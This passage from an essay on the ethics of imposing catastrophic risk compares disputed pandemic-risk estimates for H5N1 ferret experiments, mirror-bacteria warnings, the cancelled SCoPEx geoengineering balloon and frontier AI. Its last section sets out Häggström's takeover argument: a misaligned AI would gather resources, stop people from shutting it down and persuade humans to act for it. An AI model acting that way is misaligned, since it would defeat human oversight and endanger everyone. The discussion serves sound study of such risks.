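0.2% × (5% to 60%) = about 0.01% to 0.1% a year

They then assumed that a pandemic would infect 24% to 38% of the world's 7 billion people, as past flu pandemics had, and would kill between 1% and 60% of those infected:

7,000,000,000 × (24% to 38%) × (1% to 60%) = 17 million to 1.6 billion deaths

The paper gives this range as 2 million to 1.4 billion. The 2 million looks like a typo for 20 million, which fits both the inputs and the final result of 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory for each year of this work. Records from one American institute, which counted hours worked, gave a higher infection rate, about 1% per full-time worker each year.

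The research adds between about 3 in 10 million and 1 in 5,000 to each person's annual risk of dying. The higher figure is not negligible even for one person.

Lipsitch and Inglesby called the calculation illustrative. They acknowledged that it might overstate the risk, because many of these laboratories take extra precautions and because a virus that spreads between ferrets, the usual stand-ins for humans, might not spread between people. It might also understate the risk, because the 2,044 laboratory-years included laboratories at other safety levels and because some countries have laxer standards.

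### Fouchier's 33 billion years

In January 2015, Fouchier replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* that an infection would spread from his laboratory "far less frequently than once every 33 billion years".

He used the same American records, but pointed out that none of the four infections involved a virus, which put the rate of viral infection below 1 in 70,000 per worker per year. He divided that rate by 10 for his laboratory's sealed cabinets, training and other precautions, by about 3 because his staff were vaccinated against H5N1, and by 5 because they would take antiviral drugs after any suspected exposure. With ten workers, he expected less than one infection in a million years.

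He then lowered his estimate of the chance that an infected worker would pass the virus on. He divided it by 100 because vaccination and drugs would make the worker less infectious, by another 100 because the worker would go into quarantine, and by 2 because the virus had adapted to ferrets, not humans.

| | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an infection, per laboratory-year | 1 in 500 | Below 1 in 1 million | 2,000 |
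| Chance that an infection spreads | 5% to 60% | 0.00025% to 0.003% | 20,000 |
| Chance of both, per laboratory-year | 0.01% to 0.1% | At most 3 in 100 billion | About 40 million |

The two divisions by 100 make the most difference, and both depend on somebody noticing the exposure straight away. Suppose one infection in ten went unnoticed, so the worker took no drugs and went home as usual. Even if vaccination made that worker 40% less infectious, the chance of spread would be about 600 times Fouchier's figure.

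There is good reason to doubt that assumption. In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) quoted a review that found that investigators could not identify a direct cause for most laboratory infections. They also described three recent incidents in which staff at the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent out dangerous material that they believed was harmless or uncontaminated. Vaccinating the staff who send such material does not protect the people who receive it at another laboratory. Lipsitch and Inglesby found no data to support the factor of 10 or the quarantine factor of 100, and thought that drugs and vaccination together would cut infectiousness by a factor of 5 to 8.

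Fouchier also inferred too low a risk from the accident records. A record of no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is consistent with a rate as high as 3 in 2,044, or 0.15% a year, which is only slightly lower than the 0.2% he was correcting. Viral infections had also occurred in high-security laboratories in Britain, Russia, China, Singapore and Taiwan.

He was right that a careful laboratory is safer than an average one, and that its precautions should count. But the warning by Ord and colleagues about flawed safety arguments applies to his figure too. If there were a 1 in 1,000 chance that his argument was badly wrong, and the risk in that case was Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure, the total risk would be about 1 in 10 million a year, more than 3,000 times his estimate.

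The U.S. National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, for a separate assessment. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports that Gryphon put the annual chance of an accidental pandemic from all such research in the United States at 0.002% to 0.1%. Because this range covers all the country's laboratories together, it suggests a lower risk per laboratory than Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate. It is still far too high to be consistent with Fouchier's estimate, however many laboratories there were.

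### Is the research worth the risk?

Fouchier also argued that the next pandemic is far more likely to come from nature than from a laboratory. This resembles the comparison between RHIC and asteroids, but it is a better argument because flu research is meant to reduce the natural danger. If natural pandemics occur once every 30 years on average, the chance of one in any year is about 3.3%. Suppose natural and laboratory pandemics were equally deadly, and a year of work in one laboratory added a 0.01% chance of a pandemic. To offset the added risk, that work would have to prevent 0.3% of one year's expected deaths from natural pandemics. If it added a 0.1% chance, it would have to prevent 3%.

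That seems achievable if the experiments help. Their supporters say they improve vaccines and help officials judge which wild viruses to worry about. CDC scientists reported sending teams to Cambodia partly because viruses there carried mutations that ferret experiments had identified. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that nobody knew whether those viruses were more dangerous than others. The same mutation can have different effects in different strains, and the virus behind the 2009 pandemic lacked one of the best-known warning signs.

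They also found a tension in Fouchier's defence. If viruses adapted to ferrets are usually mild in humans, an escape is less dangerous, but the experiments are a poor guide to which wild viruses threaten people. Fouchier said this did not make the work less useful, because scientists can learn general principles from animals and check them before applying them to humans. That is a fair defence of basic research, but it offers the people at risk less than an early warning would.

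### The Nuremberg Code and bystanders

Lipsitch and Galvani took their ethical standard from the Nuremberg Code, the principles for experiments on humans that American judges set out in 1947 when they convicted Nazi doctors. They relied on its requirements that the risk of an experiment not exceed what the humanitarian importance of the problem justifies, and that the experiment yield benefits to society that no other method could provide. They argued that these conditions apply even more strongly to research that endangers the public.

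The condition about other methods matters because safer work, such as computer models, studies of single viral proteins or research on vaccines against many strains, might bring most of the same benefits. Only the remaining benefits could then justify the extra danger. Lipsitch and Galvani expected the safer work to do more for public health than the dangerous work. They did not need to show that the experiments were useless, and Lipsitch and Inglesby accepted that only an experiment could prove conclusively that H5N1 can become transmissible between ferrets.

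American funding rules already required applicants to show that no safer method could answer "the same scientific question". A scientist can pass this test by defining the question so narrowly that only one experiment will answer it. Lipsitch and Galvani set a much harder test by asking whether a safer method could bring the same benefit to public health. Evans (2018), in *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy*, made a similar criticism of the later American framework, which he thought overlooked how different experiments can serve the same values.

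Comparing the public with research subjects works well up to a point. A volunteer in a drug trial and a shopkeeper in Rotterdam both face a danger so that scientists can learn something. If it is wrong to endanger the volunteer when a safer study would do, it can hardly be right to endanger the shopkeeper, who never consented to the risk.

A trial needs the volunteer's body, whereas the flu experiment doesn't need anyone outside the laboratory to be infected. The virologist endangers the shopkeeper as a driver endangers a pedestrian, but doesn't use the shopkeeper as material, as the Nazi doctors used people. That may make the wrong less serious, but a virologist should still choose a safer method if it works just as well, as a driver should take an empty road if it is just as good a route.

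The larger difference is that Lipsitch and Galvani did not apply the Nuremberg Code's first principle to the public. That principle makes the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential", according to *The Nuremberg Code*, a critique of the Code's origins. Applying it to the public would have given everyone a veto over almost any work with infectious microbes, including much of the safer work Lipsitch and Galvani recommended.

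In a trial, researchers decide whether the benefits justify the risk, and then each volunteer decides for themselves. When the risk falls on bystanders, only the people weighing the benefits decide. The Code's conditions other than consent can therefore help to show whether an experiment is justified, but not who is entitled to decide that. Lipsitch and Galvani recognized part of this problem. They wanted an impartial assessment and an international agreement on acceptable risks, and they didn't want the people performing or funding the research to dominate the discussion.

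### Who gave permission

In practice, the funders decided whether the research went ahead. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* reports that a single NIH grant programme funded both 2011 studies. An American agency had paid for work in the Netherlands that could have endangered everyone, and the public debate began only after the viruses had been made. Klotz and Sylvester (2014), in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, found no international rules for deciding whether such a project should go ahead.

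Flu researchers started the 2012 pause themselves and also ended it. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* describes the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson's complaint that the decision to resume did not reflect the views of governments, funders and international organizations. He had a point, because although scientists need nobody's permission to stop endangering other people, resuming the work exposes the public to the risk again.

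In October 2014 the U.S. government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza or the SARS and MERS coronaviruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The pause possibly affected about 18 NIH projects, and the government could only ask other researchers to pause voluntarily. It lifted the pause in December 2017, when the health department adopted a framework for reviewing such proposals before funding them.

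The COVID-19 pandemic led to broader rules, partly because of concern about American-funded work on bat viruses in Wuhan, China. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) describes a May 2024 policy that required special review for more experiments. A year later, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" while officials wrote a stricter policy.

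That policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, appeared on 20 July 2026 and replaced the earlier rules. It bans federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as making a microbe more transmissible or recreating an extinct one, if the result could seriously harm society. Borderline proposals go to a single review body whose members must have no conflicts of interest.

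Having a review body is clearly better than letting the agency that wants the results judge the danger alone. But the body only makes recommendations, and the funding agency still decides. The policy sets no figure for an acceptable risk, and people in other countries have no part in the review.

Scientists disagree about the new rules. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the American Society for Microbiology as saying the rules would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Lipsitch, who had campaigned for stricter controls, said they could prove too permissive or too restrictive, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and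 is treatable.

### Research without public money

A funder can refuse to pay for an experiment but cannot forbid it. The 2024 policy gave the government no direct control over privately funded research, as Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in *The New York Times*. Institutions with any federal life-science money were still expected to apply similar oversight to their other work. The 2026 policy requires such institutions to report dangerous experiments funded by others. It only encourages institutions without federal money to follow equivalent procedures, though failing to do so may count against them if they ever apply for it.

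A company that never seeks a federal grant can therefore ignore most of this policy. The policy acknowledges that stopping all such research in the United States would take legislation. In September 2025 a Senate committee advanced the *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), which would establish a Life Sciences Research Security Board. The next president would find it harder to abolish a board created by Congress than one created by a policy document.

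Funding decisions are a weak form of authorization. Congress votes for a research budget, and officials and scientists then choose the experiments, so no elected body approves the particular risk. Privately funded research lacks even that indirect permission.

### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, scientists objected to the creation of mirror bacteria, which no one had yet made. Many molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands, but life mostly uses only one. A mirror bacterium would consist of the opposite forms. Immune systems might fail to recognize it, and natural predators might be unable to eat it, so it could spread unchecked through people, animals and plants.

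CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* describes how 38 scientists, including researchers who might have built mirror organisms, warned against the work and called for it not to proceed. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that John Glass, a synthetic biologist, later said nearly everyone agreed that creating mirror life was "a very, very bad idea".

These scientists had less reason to play down the danger than the physicists who reviewed RHIC, since they were arguing against work that could have made their careers. Stopping was also easy, because no finished machine would sit idle. They did not need the world's consent, because they were asking not to expose anyone to the risk. Their request did have a downside, since mirror-image molecules might lead to better medicines. Regulators will have to decide how far that chemistry can go before it makes a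 mirror organism much easier to build.

In 2025 the U.S. National Academies considered the question, while some scientists pressed for a ban or heavy restrictions, as Cara (2026) describes in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* The American policy of July 2026 barred federal funding for creating mirror organisms. But no government had outlawed the research by September, according to 虎嗅网, and scientists disagreed about whether a ban was premature. In November, Nield (2026) reported in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* that researchers may have found a way to detect mirror life. Such a method could reveal that somebody had ignored the warning, though perhaps only after the organism existed.

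## Solar geoengineering: asking people who can say no

The biologists who warned against mirror bacteria asked other scientists not to start making them. Opponents of solar geoengineering also ask scientists not to start, but their case is harder to make because cooling the planet might save many lives. In 2021, objections from an Indigenous organization in northern Europe kept an experimental balloon from ever flying, even though the flight would have released nothing into the air.

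### A small trial and a long commitment

In stratospheric aerosol injection, the most prominent form of solar geoengineering, aircraft would spread fine particles about 20 kilometres up to reflect a little sunlight back into space. The 1991 eruption of the volcano Mount Pinatubo had a similar effect, cooling the world by about half a degree Celsius for a year or two. Clark (2023) contrasts the method's low cost with the trillions of dollars a year that a global move to renewable energy would take. But some regions might fare worse than others, and the oceans would keep getting more acidic because the method doesn't remove carbon dioxide.

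A field trial has almost none of these effects. Harvard University's planned experiment would have released at most about two kilograms of particles per flight. Noticeably cooling the planet would take millions of tonnes a year, at least a billion times as much.

Particles fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, so somebody would have to keep replacing them. A war or an economic collapse could suddenly stop that work. If greenhouse gases had built up by then, the warming that the particles had hidden would quickly return, which researchers call termination shock. If the particles were hiding one degree of warming and most of it returned within ten years, the world would warm about four times as fast as it does now.

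Wong (2014) argued in *Maintenance Required* that ethical debate was liable to overlook this need for upkeep. The upkeep matters for consent because the people who start the cooling also decide for later generations, who would need decades to wind it down safely if they disliked it.

### Harvard's balloon

Two Harvard professors, David Keith and Frank Keutsch, led the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx. They wanted a steerable balloon to release a small plume of particles and measure how it behaved. Harvard set up an outside advisory committee in 2019, about five years after the idea took shape. The research team, the Keutsch Group, promised not to fly the balloon without the committee's formal recommendation.

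The team planned a first flight from Kiruna, in northern Sweden, for June 2021. It would test the balloon's steering, power and communications, and would carry no equipment for releasing particles. The team said other organizations had made more than 300 stratospheric balloon flights in 2019. The team chose Sweden mainly because no American operator could offer a suitable launch that summer, and because the balloon would come down where very few people live.

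That area is part of the homeland of the Saami, an Indigenous people of Norway, Sweden, Finland and Russia, some of whom herd reindeer. Nobody from the project contacted the Saami Council, which represents Saami organizations in all four countries. *Dimming the midnight sun?* (Oksanen, 2023) reports that the Indigenous Environmental Network, a campaign group, told the council about the flight.

The Saami Council and Swedish environmental groups sent the advisory committee an *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights* on 24 February 2021. They complained that nobody had consulted the Saami or Swedish society at large, and warned that the technology could have catastrophic consequences. They also objected that nearly all the committee's members were American citizens or residents. And they rejected the committee's draft plan for public engagement,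 which said that no research project should have to answer questions about moral hazard, here the danger that hope of a technical fix will weaken efforts to cut emissions. Hansson's complaint about informed consent applies to this plan, because the plan invited people to discuss a proposal but excluded the question that many of them cared about most.

In late March, Harvard and the Swedish Space Corporation, the state-owned company that was to launch the balloon, jointly dropped the flight for that year, according to the Saami Council's *Petition*. The advisory committee recommended suspending any Swedish flight until it had held discussions with the public there, including Indigenous people, and the researchers agreed. The committee never held those discussions. Keith left for the University of Chicago in 2023, and Harvard announced the end of the project in March 2024.

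The Saami Council's *Annual Report 2021* had already listed stopping SCoPEx among the year's results. That claim seems fair for the Swedish flight, but other factors contributed to the final cancellation. Frumkin and Peng report in *Controversial Harvard Geoengineering Project Abandoned After Advisory Committee Report* that Keith blamed critical news coverage and pressure from climate activists.

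### A right to refuse, or only influence?

The Saami Council, a non-governmental organization, had no legal power to ground the balloon. Its letter worked because the launch company and Harvard chose to act on it.

The best argument that the Saami were entitled to more comes from the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. Under the declaration, which Sweden voted for in 2007, states should seek Indigenous peoples' free, prior and informed consent before approving projects that affect their lands. It is not legally binding, and people could dispute whether a balloon that released nothing would have affected any land. Oksanen nevertheless treats consultation as a requirement that the project failed to meet. He also explains that Indigenous groups tend to say no early because developers have often "consulted" them about decisions already made, and because a project is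 much harder to stop once someone has spent money on it. Brookhaven's finished collider is an example.

Åsa Larsson Blind, the council's vice-president, told C2G (2022), a group working on the governance of such technologies, that the experiment was very limited. She said the council opposed it because it objected to developing the technology at all, not because of local environmental damage. In the council's view, solar geoengineering does not address the causes of climate change and continues the attitude that humans are entitled to control nature, which created the problem.

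The council made two claims, much as Australia did against France. The Saami, like Australia, had a good claim to be asked about anything done on their own territory, even if it was harmless. But the council's letter also said there were no acceptable reasons for conducting SCoPEx "either in Sweden or elsewhere". A people's rights over its own land cannot support a demand about what others do elsewhere.

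Larsson Blind said the Saami had spoken up because they too would be affected, not because they would be affected more. She did not claim that they had a special right to decide for others. When the interviewer asked how to balance their concerns against the needs of people in tropical countries, she answered that all the peoples concerned should take part in the decision. That is reasonable, but it leaves open who may refuse if those peoples disagree.

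More than 35 Indigenous organizations signed a later letter against the project, according to Geoengineering Monitor, a campaign site. The letter shows that the objection had support well beyond Sweden, but it doesn't show that the signatories spoke for all Indigenous people, let alone humanity. Oksanen describes a cloud-brightening experiment near Australia's Great Barrier Reef that went ahead with the consent of the local Manduburra organization, which sent an observer. In Haida Gwaii, off western Canada, one of two Haida band councils approved an experiment that fertilized the ocean with iron, but many Haida people rejected it. If a community of a few thousand can dispute who consented on its behalf, a claim to speak for the world needs very strong support.

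### Must the whole world agree?

The Saami Council wanted no research of this kind without full global consensus that it was acceptable. This would give every dissenter a veto and lead to stalemate. The Oxford Principles, an influential set of guidelines for geoengineering, are less demanding. Under them, researchers should, wherever possible, notify and consult the people their work affects and "ideally" obtain their prior informed consent.

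The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong examined what such demands mean. Wong, in *Consenting to Geoengineering* (2016), distinguished three models:

- **Explicit consent:** people directly agree to the decision. Wong accepts Hansson's objections to requiring this of everyone, and adds that researchers would struggle to inform people about effects that nobody understands.
- **Implied consent:** people have already accepted another technology with a similar level of risk. This requires an objective way to compare the two, which is doubtful when the probabilities are unknown. It also lets experts infer the public's consent without asking.
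- **Hypothetical consent:** people would agree under suitable conditions. Wong thinks these are especially hard to settle here, because geoengineering raises deep questions about the good life and our relation to nature.

Wong mainly argues that writers on geoengineering usually assume that explicit consent is necessary without defending that assumption. He traces it to the ideal of participatory democracy, in which a decision is legitimate only if the people subject to it have taken part in deliberating about it. Someone who prefers representative democracy might be satisfied if legitimate representatives decided. So geoengineering is not necessarily illegitimate just because 8 billion people cannot each consent to it.

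Wong uses this point to question a stronger claim, made by some social scientists including Phil Macnaghten and Bronislaw Szerszynski, that stratospheric aerosol injection is inherently undemocratic because nobody could opt out of it or directly control its course. He replies that these features make it undemocratic only by the standards of one kind of democracy. His reply seems correct, though limited. Nobody can opt out of a national defence policy either, and few people deny that parliaments may set one.

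In 2009, David Morrow, Robert Kopp and Michael Oppenheimer proposed informed consent as a rule for geoengineering research. By 2013 they thought it was the wrong standard, and called instead for decisions by legitimate political institutions that represent everyone affected and respect their moral rights. This is more practical than asking each person, but no such institution exists for the whole world. If a single country starts cooling the planet, people who believe in representative democracy therefore have nearly as much reason to object as those who think everyone affected should take part directly in the decision.

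Wong leaves the choice between these views open. He suggests either arguing openly for one political ideal and deriving a model of consent from it, or fitting the model to the technology and to the political beliefs of the people concerned. The second approach suggests different rules for trials and deployment. In a balloon trial, the people living under the flight path are few enough to ask, and they can say no without deciding anything for the rest of the world. Deployment would need authorization from governments, with all the weaknesses of that method.

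The usual objection to treating a trial as a local matter is that research leads to deployment. Wong cites arguments that research programmes create vested interests and institutional momentum, and take money from other climate measures. Keith accepts that moral hazard is a legitimate concern but denies that it justifies stopping research. He compares his critics to people who oppose airbags because safer cars encourage careless driving. The comparison helps him less than it seems to, because an airbag protects the person in the car but not the pedestrians endangered by careless driving. Similarly, the people most exposed to a failed climate policy are mostly not the ones who would use it as an excuse to keep emitting.

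### Can a refusal wrong someone?

Some scientists replied to the Saami Council that stopping research could be riskier than doing it. Northeastern University's *An Indigenous Group’s Objection to Geoengineering Spurs a Debate About Social Justice* cites climate scientist Ken Caldeira, who said the world might one day urgently need solar geoengineering.

A farmer in a hot, poor country may have produced hardly any greenhouse gas, and nobody asked for her consent to the emissions that now threaten her crops and her life. If particles could safely reduce the heat, a rule requiring everyone's agreement before anyone studied them would leave her exposed to that danger. She could say that the people blocking the research were also imposing a risk on her.

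This argument is strong against a worldwide veto on research but much weaker against a community that declines to host an experiment. The farmer has no claim to the use of Saami land, and Harvard could have looked for another launch site. If anyone owes her protection, the countries and companies that caused most of the warming owe it first. The Saami are also suffering from climate change. Oksanen describes winter thaws that cover the pastures with ice and force herders to buy costly emergency fodder.

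The argument also assumes that research would help her. Research could be useful even if it showed that the particles would weaken the rains she depends on, but it could also leave her worse off by encouraging rich countries to keep polluting. Nobody can speak for her with much confidence, and neither Harvard nor the Saami Council had asked her.

### Public money and private companies

In 2025, Britain's government-funded Advanced Research and Invention Agency announced a £56.8 million programme on cooling the climate, including five small outdoor experiments. One would carry milligrams of mineral dust into the stratosphere and bring it back without releasing any. The agency promised to publish an environmental assessment and consult local people before each outdoor experiment, and said it would not fund deployment. Parliament could withdraw the agency's funding, but it gave the agency unusual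 freedom to choose projects and exempted it from freedom of information law. Elected politicians' approval therefore applies more to the agency's budget than to the experiments.

Make Sunsets, an American start-up, asked for much less permission. It launches balloons filled with sulphur dioxide and sells "cooling credits" to people who want to offset their emissions. The amounts are far too small to affect the climate. Mexico announced a ban on such experiments in 2023 after the company launched balloons there without telling the government. According to *Solar Geoengineering in 2025*, a round-up of the field, the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency demanded information from the company that year, after more than 120 launches, and the company said it was open to oversight. Its founders argue that there is no time left for endless modelling. Green Prophet, an environmental news site, reported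 that the company took in $9,414 in one month, spent $40,135 and had $969,009 in the bank. *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (Kloosterman, 2026) reported that by December 2026 it had 13 months of cash left.

Its customers can consent only to the effects on themselves. Being open to regulation after 120 launches is a poor substitute for asking first, even when the launches are harmless.

Stardust, a company developing its own reflective particles, has far more money. It has raised $75 million, about as much as the whole British programme. *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* (Young, 2026) reports that the company wants governments as its customers. Selling only to governments is a better policy than launching first, since it leaves the decision to bodies with some authority to make it. However, a government that ordered the cooling could authorize it only for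 its own people. Everyone else would be exposed without having agreed, as Australians were to fallout from French nuclear tests, and the company would have a financial interest in finding a willing buyer.

A lone company seems unlikely to gain control of the climate. *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (Salata Institute, 2026) reports a researcher's finding that rogue actors probably could not do so. States are the greater concern. *Planetary Power* (Lazard, 2026) argues that both states and private firms increasingly treat solar geoengineering as a source of strategic advantage, while regulation lags behind.

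There is still no binding global rule on solar geoengineering. Members of the UN's biodiversity convention agreed that no solar geoengineering that causes significant cross-border harm should proceed unless it met certain conditions. Mongabay's *Geoengineering gains momentum but governance is lacking critics say* (2024) notes that their decision is not legally binding and leaves room for small field experiments. In October 2026, more than 250 people met in Iceland to discuss intervening in the climate. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) found them deeply divided over money, governance and deployment. Kushnir (2026), in *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement*, observed that as of December the world had not decided whether to use the technology.

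### What the objection achieved, and what it cost

The Saami Council and its allies stopped SCoPEx before its first flight. Protesters against fallout got a treaty only after governments had carried out hundreds of tests, and Kent could correct Brookhaven's figures but could not delay its collider. The council made people discuss whether anyone should develop the technology, without having to show that the balloon was dangerous. Brookhaven never put a similar question to the public in its safety review.

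The Saami Council had advantages that earlier objectors lacked. Harvard had announced its plans and agreed to wait for a committee to review them, and the flight depended on a Swedish state company that could easily refuse. Stopping the flight also meant giving up less than abandoning a weapon in wartime or leaving a finished collider idle.

However, the process made it much easier to refuse the research than to approve it. Nobody had the authority to approve it for people in Nigeria or Bangladesh, and because the committee never held its public discussions, nobody learned what most Swedes or most Saami thought. In *Brief Reflections on the SCoPEx Advisory Committee and Implications for Research Governance*, Talati (2024), a former co-chair, writes that the committee came too late, after the experiment had been designed. She still values its guidance on safety, conflicts of interest and public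 engagement, which later projects could use. *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?* (Jinnah, Talati and colleagues, 2024) recommends standardized or centralized oversight, so that each team does not have to invent its own.

SCoPEx's cancellation prevented measurements that would have tested computer models of how particles behave in the stratosphere, and it may also discourage openness. In Legal Planet's *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee*, Louise Bedsworth, who chaired the committee, quotes one of the project's lead investigators as saying that "if we do this again, we won't be open in the same way". She fears that other researchers will draw the same lesson, especially since elected officials in Alameda, California, halted a cloud-brightening experiment in 2024. Physics Today's *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering*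 reports that publicly visible experiments have met strong resistance while similar work advances in less visible settings.

Researchers have some reason to think that secrecy gives them an advantage. Harvard's team submitted its plans to a committee and never flew, while Make Sunsets launched more than 120 balloons. Requiring notice and permission before every launch, regardless of who funds it, would remove that advantage.

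## Frontier AI: does the ethics of imposed risk carry over?

Harvard never flew its harmless balloon, but AI companies have kept releasing more capable models even though some of their own leaders put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% or more. The physicists at Los Alamos and Brookhaven defended their experiments by arguing that a disaster was practically impossible, whereas many of the people building frontier AI don't claim this about their work.

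### Why some researchers fear a catastrophe

The main worry is that people will lose control of a system more capable than they are. Häggström sets out the argument in three steps. First, it is possible to build a machine far better than humans at the kinds of thinking that would help it take over the world. Second, somebody could build one fairly soon. Third, unless its developers give it goals that fit human values, which researchers call alignment, it may pursue other goals at our expense. Almost any goal would give such a system a reason to gather resources and to stop people from shutting it down. Häggström considers the timing the most debatable step. He doesn't think the lack of a robot body would protect us, because an AI could persuade people to act for it.

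Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, expects humanity to permanently lose control if anyone builds superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) without better alignment. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes him adding that "most people could die". Others worry more about people using AI to make biological weapons or attack infrastructure.

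Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, thinks an AI catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear one. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, takes the danger seriously but distrusts attempts to predict AI behaviour from first principles, because neat theories often turn out wrong. Häggström replies in *Full speed ahead!* that Amodei should explain concretely why this particular prediction of danger would turn out wrong in humanity's favour. Amodei has a point about theory, but it also counts against confident predictions of safety.

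Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that critics also accuse the companies of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that suits them. Those motives might explain some public statements, but they poorly explain why Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 to warn the public and said that executives expressed more fear in private than to the press.

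### What people estimate

In a 2023 survey, AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the results for 1,321 of them. Organizers of a meeting on existential risk asked 59 participants a similar question for the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers a narrower outcome, an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) summarizes a survey of national security professionals about a smaller disaster.

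Individual estimates come mostly from interviews and social media. Amodei gave his at a conference, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, posted his in reply to Coxon. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports the estimate of Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning pioneer of the field, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists LeCun's.

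| Who | Date | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| AI experts | May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people by 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
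| National security professionals | Published September 2026 | AI kills at least 10 million people by 2050 | 40% of them said at least 5% |
| Dario Amodei | September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% |
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | AI kills all humans within ten years | Over 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Reported September 2026 | AI wipes out humanity | 10% to 20% |
| Yann LeCun | Reported August 2025 | "Doom", loosely defined | Below 0.01% |

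These figures are hard to compare because they describe different outcomes. Disempowerment need not kill anyone, and things could go very badly without ending humanity. People who attend a meeting on existential risk are also likely to rate that risk highly. Hinton calls all such numbers "a wild guess". Agreement among AI models adds little evidence, since they learned from much of the same human writing. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) found that 241 models gave a median estimate of 10% and differed far less than human experts did.

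Still, most of the estimates are far higher than those in the earlier cases. The median expert estimates that, if AI progresses rapidly, there is a 5% chance of a catastrophe by 2050 that would kill at least 800 million people, or at least 40 million expected deaths. Even LeCun's ceiling of 0.01% would allow up to 800,000 expected deaths if "doom" meant extinction. That ceiling equals the 1 in 10,000 risk that Brookhaven's reviewers first called comfortable and then stopped defending. Calling the risk negligible would require a much lower estimate and a good argument for it.

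### The taxi driver and the chief executive

Häggström's taxi driver asks a family of passengers whether to jump a rising bridge. The driver stands for Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who in August 2025 was deciding whether to release its GPT-5 model. Häggström notes three differences between the cases. The passengers know the risk is 1%, while nobody has a reliable figure for a new model. AI might do far more good than the jump, but it might also kill far more people. The driver also asks the passengers, while Altman did not ask the people he would put at risk. Häggström thinks all three differences give Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver has.

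The first two could also favour Altman, since the true risk might be far below 1% and the benefits might far exceed five saved minutes. Häggström answers that developers must show convincingly, before release, that the risk is small. The burden of proof seems to belong with them, because the people exposed cannot examine the model themselves. OpenAI released GPT-5 that month and no catastrophe followed, but that does not justify the decision, just as the bridge holding did not justify Hansson's engineer in sending a heavy load over it at even odds of collapse.

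Häggström also compares the release of an earlier model, GPT-4, with the Trinity test. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable of" copying itself and gathering resources on its own, and that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks". This reminds him of the call for further work that ended the report on igniting the atmosphere. Unlike the Manhattan Project, which kept its doubts secret, OpenAI published its own. But OpenAI had only the results of some tests, while Bethe and his colleagues had a physical argument with a very large margin.

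Häggström accepts Hansson's objection to a universal veto. He still thinks the companies owe the public "democratically legitimate collective consent", partly because AI would transform work and society even if nothing went wrong. He had in mind elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it, and he found nothing like that in 2025. In *Full speed ahead!*, he asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. Strictly speaking, this would be authorization rather than consent, since it would bind people who voted no. A world vote would include foreigners, who can't vote in American elections, but nobody can organize one.

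### Two percent, again and again

In a February 2023 post, *Should GPT exist?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the "Faust parameter", the highest probability of extinction a person would accept for the sake of continued AI development. His own was 2%, or 160 million expected deaths. According to Häggström, Aaronson reasoned that many other things threaten to wipe us out, and that the hope of AI saving us from them is worth that risk. Häggström won't name his own figure but says it is far below the present risk, which he judges to be above 10%.

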